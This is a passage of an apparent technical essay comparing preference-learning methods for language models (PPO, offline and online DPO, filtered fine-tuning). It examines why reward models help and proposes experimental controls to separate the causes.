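Moving from demonstrations to filtered fine-tuning doesn't separate them either, because it introduces both at once, along with training on the model's own text. Having people choose directly among the model's own samples would remove the reward model's generalisation and keep the rest. AlpacaFarm did this when it fine-tuned on preferred responses, and the model got worse. But people chose between two responses while the reward model chose among 16, so the strength of selection also differed.

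To find out what the reward model contributes, one has to compare methods with and without it, such as PPO and DPO.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that, in theory, training a reward model first should not help. A reward model trained on human comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements.

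They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. Any policy defines a reward, the log-probability it gives to a response:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss lets us fit a policy $\hat\pi$ directly to the comparisons, much like DPO without its reference model. Suppose a separate reward model can represent exactly the same scores. Fitting it minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The policy that maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning therefore ends at the same policy as direct fitting. With a further assumption, the same result holds for ordinary DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty.

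In practice, the reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the same data and starting checkpoint for the policy and the reward model. The offline method applied DPO to the human comparisons. The online method sampled 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and the worst. The online models scored higher when GPT-4o judged the results, and their lead stayed at 10 to 12 points when the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

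The comparison is unusually well controlled. Both methods used the same loss, settings and number of updates, with three random seeds each. The researchers tuned offline DPO until it scored well above the results in earlier work, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the result.

However, the model generated all its "online" samples in one batch before training, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of refreshing them frequently. It also includes neither PPO nor filtered fine-tuning, and both methods it compares have a negative gradient.

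### Explanations for the online advantage

Swamy and colleagues test five explanations before proposing their own:

- **Own samples are more useful to learn from.** They object that nobody has identified a mechanism. The labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, and in theory one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling at all.
- **Offline training fails to keep the model close to its starting point.** Both methods in their experiment used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained. They accept that this could still contribute.
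- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if they add no information.** Nearly tripling the number of training examples, by sampling on additional prompts, barely changed the online model's win rate.
- **Reward models can learn from more varied data than policies can.** The researchers repeated the experiment with comparisons between samples from the supervised model only, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO.
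- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** The separate reward model did select better summaries in best-of-$n$ sampling than the reward implied by a policy. But it also predicted familiar comparisons better, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning can outperform offline DPO is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that for many tasks it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Neural networks also tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. On this account, training first finds a relatively simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that is optimal for it. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including those that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward model.

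This may seem to contradict the equivalence proof, since each reward determines a policy and each policy determines a reward. But the two can differ greatly in complexity. A reward model scores finished text. A policy has to choose the next token $a$ after partial text $s$, and for the optimal policy the logit of that token is, up to a constant,

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\ \text{starting with}\ s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

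The sum covers every way the response could continue. DPO learns these values directly from the comparisons, so it has to learn the consequences of each token as well as which finished responses are good.

To check whether judging summaries is relatively simple, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.

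They then tested two tasks where judging should be about as hard as generating. The first was writing two-word summaries, which require little planning ahead. Online training improved on offline DPO by only about one point. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. Judging this well would require the reference for each post, and with the reference, writing a good summary would be trivial. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline training helped slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

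### How strong the evidence for the gap is

These successful predictions are good evidence, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset can cover a larger share of them, and an offline method has less need to generalise. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the offline training pairs were the best and worst of 25 samples from the supervised model, ranked by the true metric, so offline training already had most of what the online method normally adds.

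The experiment with comparisons labelled by GPT-4o raises another difficulty, because online DPO only matched offline DPO when training started from the supervised model. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online training in that case amounted to relabelling samples from the same model with a less accurate judge. But if searching only among policies that suit a simple judge were a large advantage, it should have helped here too. The result fits better with the view that much of the online advantage comes from replacing other models' responses with the model's own.

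AlpacaFarm's results support the same conclusion. Its comparisons were also between the starting model's own responses, and DPO tied with PPO when the feedback was simulated. A round of online DPO improves a model after offline DPO has finished, and it did so even in the experiment with GPT-4o's labels. The generation-verification gap may still explain this improvement.

Liu and colleagues had earlier made a simpler form of the argument. They wrote that a language model learns better from an explicit reward model because comparing two responses is easier to learn than generating good ones. Their main results don't isolate this effect, because the reward model had 11 billion parameters and the policy had 770 million, so the policy may have benefited from the larger model's knowledge.

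They also trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, the same size as the reward model. Switching DPO from human-labelled pairs to the model's own samples, labelled by the reward model, raised the win rate from 85.0% to 85.7% on summaries and from 52.8% to 66.8% on dialogue. A difference in size therefore doesn't explain the gain on dialogue. But the switch changed the source of both the responses and the labels, so the gain could come from either.

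### What each explanation predicts for filtered fine-tuning

These explanations are about why online training beats offline training, but each also has consequences for filtered fine-tuning. The table lists those consequences and adds the negative gradient, which Tajwar and colleagues emphasise.

| Explanation | Prediction for filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Judging is easier than generating | It shares much of PPO's advantage over offline training, and that advantage shrinks on tasks such as two-word summaries |
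| Own samples are more useful | It improves with more frequent sampling, and human labels on the same samples work at least as well as a reward model's |
| Offline training drifts too far | One round works well because the samples come from the starting model, while later rounds need a KL penalty or a restart |
| Extra samples ease optimisation | It keeps improving with more samples, even when the reward model has nothing new to teach |
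| Reward models generalise better | It helps most on responses unlike those in the human data, and a separate reward model is a better filter than DPO's implied reward |
| Negative gradients are needed | It falls short even with fresh samples, especially when good responses are rare |

Swamy and colleagues' explanation, the generation-verification gap, doesn't clearly predict how filtering and PPO should differ, because both use the reward model. If the gap were the whole explanation, any difference between them would come from how well each one optimises the same reward. So the comparison between filtering and PPO, though central to this literature, can't confirm or refute the explanation.

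A better test would compare filtering with an offline method that also trains only on good responses, such as fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. The researchers would run both methods on ordinary summaries and on two-word ones. If the gap explains the benefit of the reward model, filtering should clearly beat the offline method on ordinary summaries but barely beat it on two-word ones.

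When a checker judges the answers, there is no reward model to learn, so an explanation that depends on learning one can't account for a difference between filtering and GRPO. Both methods receive the same correct judgements.

### Controls that are usually missing

Many studies compare a model trained on its own filtered samples only with the same model before that training and with a model trained by reinforcement learning. They leave out a control trained on its own unfiltered samples, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training and how much from choosing good responses.

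In theory, training on unfiltered samples should not change the policy, because the gradients average to zero at the first step and, with unlimited samples, the unchanged policy fits them best. In practice, several passes over a limited set can concentrate the policy on the responses in that set. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect, because the model learns to copy a sharper version of its own distribution.

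Gulcehre and colleagues trained a translation model without a filter as a control, and this raised the reward about a seventh as much as training with one. Chaudhry's random-reward run is the equivalent control for reinforcement learning.

Chow and colleagues compared four ways to choose training examples from Gemma 2B's own samples, with 16 solutions to each MATH problem:

- the solution that a learned verifier scored highest
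- all 16 solutions
- 16 solutions drawn again from the same set, with repeats, in proportion to their verifier scores
- a solution with the most common final answer

They measured *best-of-n accuracy*, the share of problems solved when the learned verifier chooses among $n$ new solutions. They plot the four results without printing their values, and report that all four improved on the original model but did worse than their reinforcement learning method. With 32 solutions to choose from, the original model scored 26.8% and the reinforcement learning method 30.8%, so the gains from distillation were smaller than 4 percentage points.

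The improvement from training on all 16 solutions is the most informative result because it required no selection. So some of the gain from distilling best-of-16 may come from training on more of the model's own text, perhaps because this makes its solutions more consistent and leaves fewer strange ones for the verifier to select by mistake. The majority-vote result similarly suggests that some improvement is possible without a reward model or a checker. One can't tell what fraction of the best-of-16 gain either control accounts for without the values and their errors.

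The reinforcement learning method differed from the distillation methods in more than its use of a policy gradient, so its lead does not measure what the policy gradient adds. It used the true answers as its reward, while the distillation methods did not. It also trained specifically for the case where a verifier picks from 32 solutions. With the settings that Chow and colleagues list, it would have generated about 2.6 million solutions, compared with 192,000 for distillation.

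Several other controls would help separate the causes:

| Control | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Train on randomly chosen own samples, as many as the filter keeps | the effect of selection, with the amount of training fixed |
| Use the reward model to filter other models' responses | the value of the model's own samples |
| Have people choose among the same samples as the reward model | errors in the reward model's judgements |
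| Run a policy gradient with every negative advantage set to zero | the negative gradient |
| Run PPO with new samples only as often as expert iteration draws them | the refresh rate |

Measuring how the negative gradient and fresh samples interact would take four PPO runs: an ordinary run, one with negative advantages set to zero, one that samples new responses less often, and one with both changes. None of these runs would need a new algorithm.
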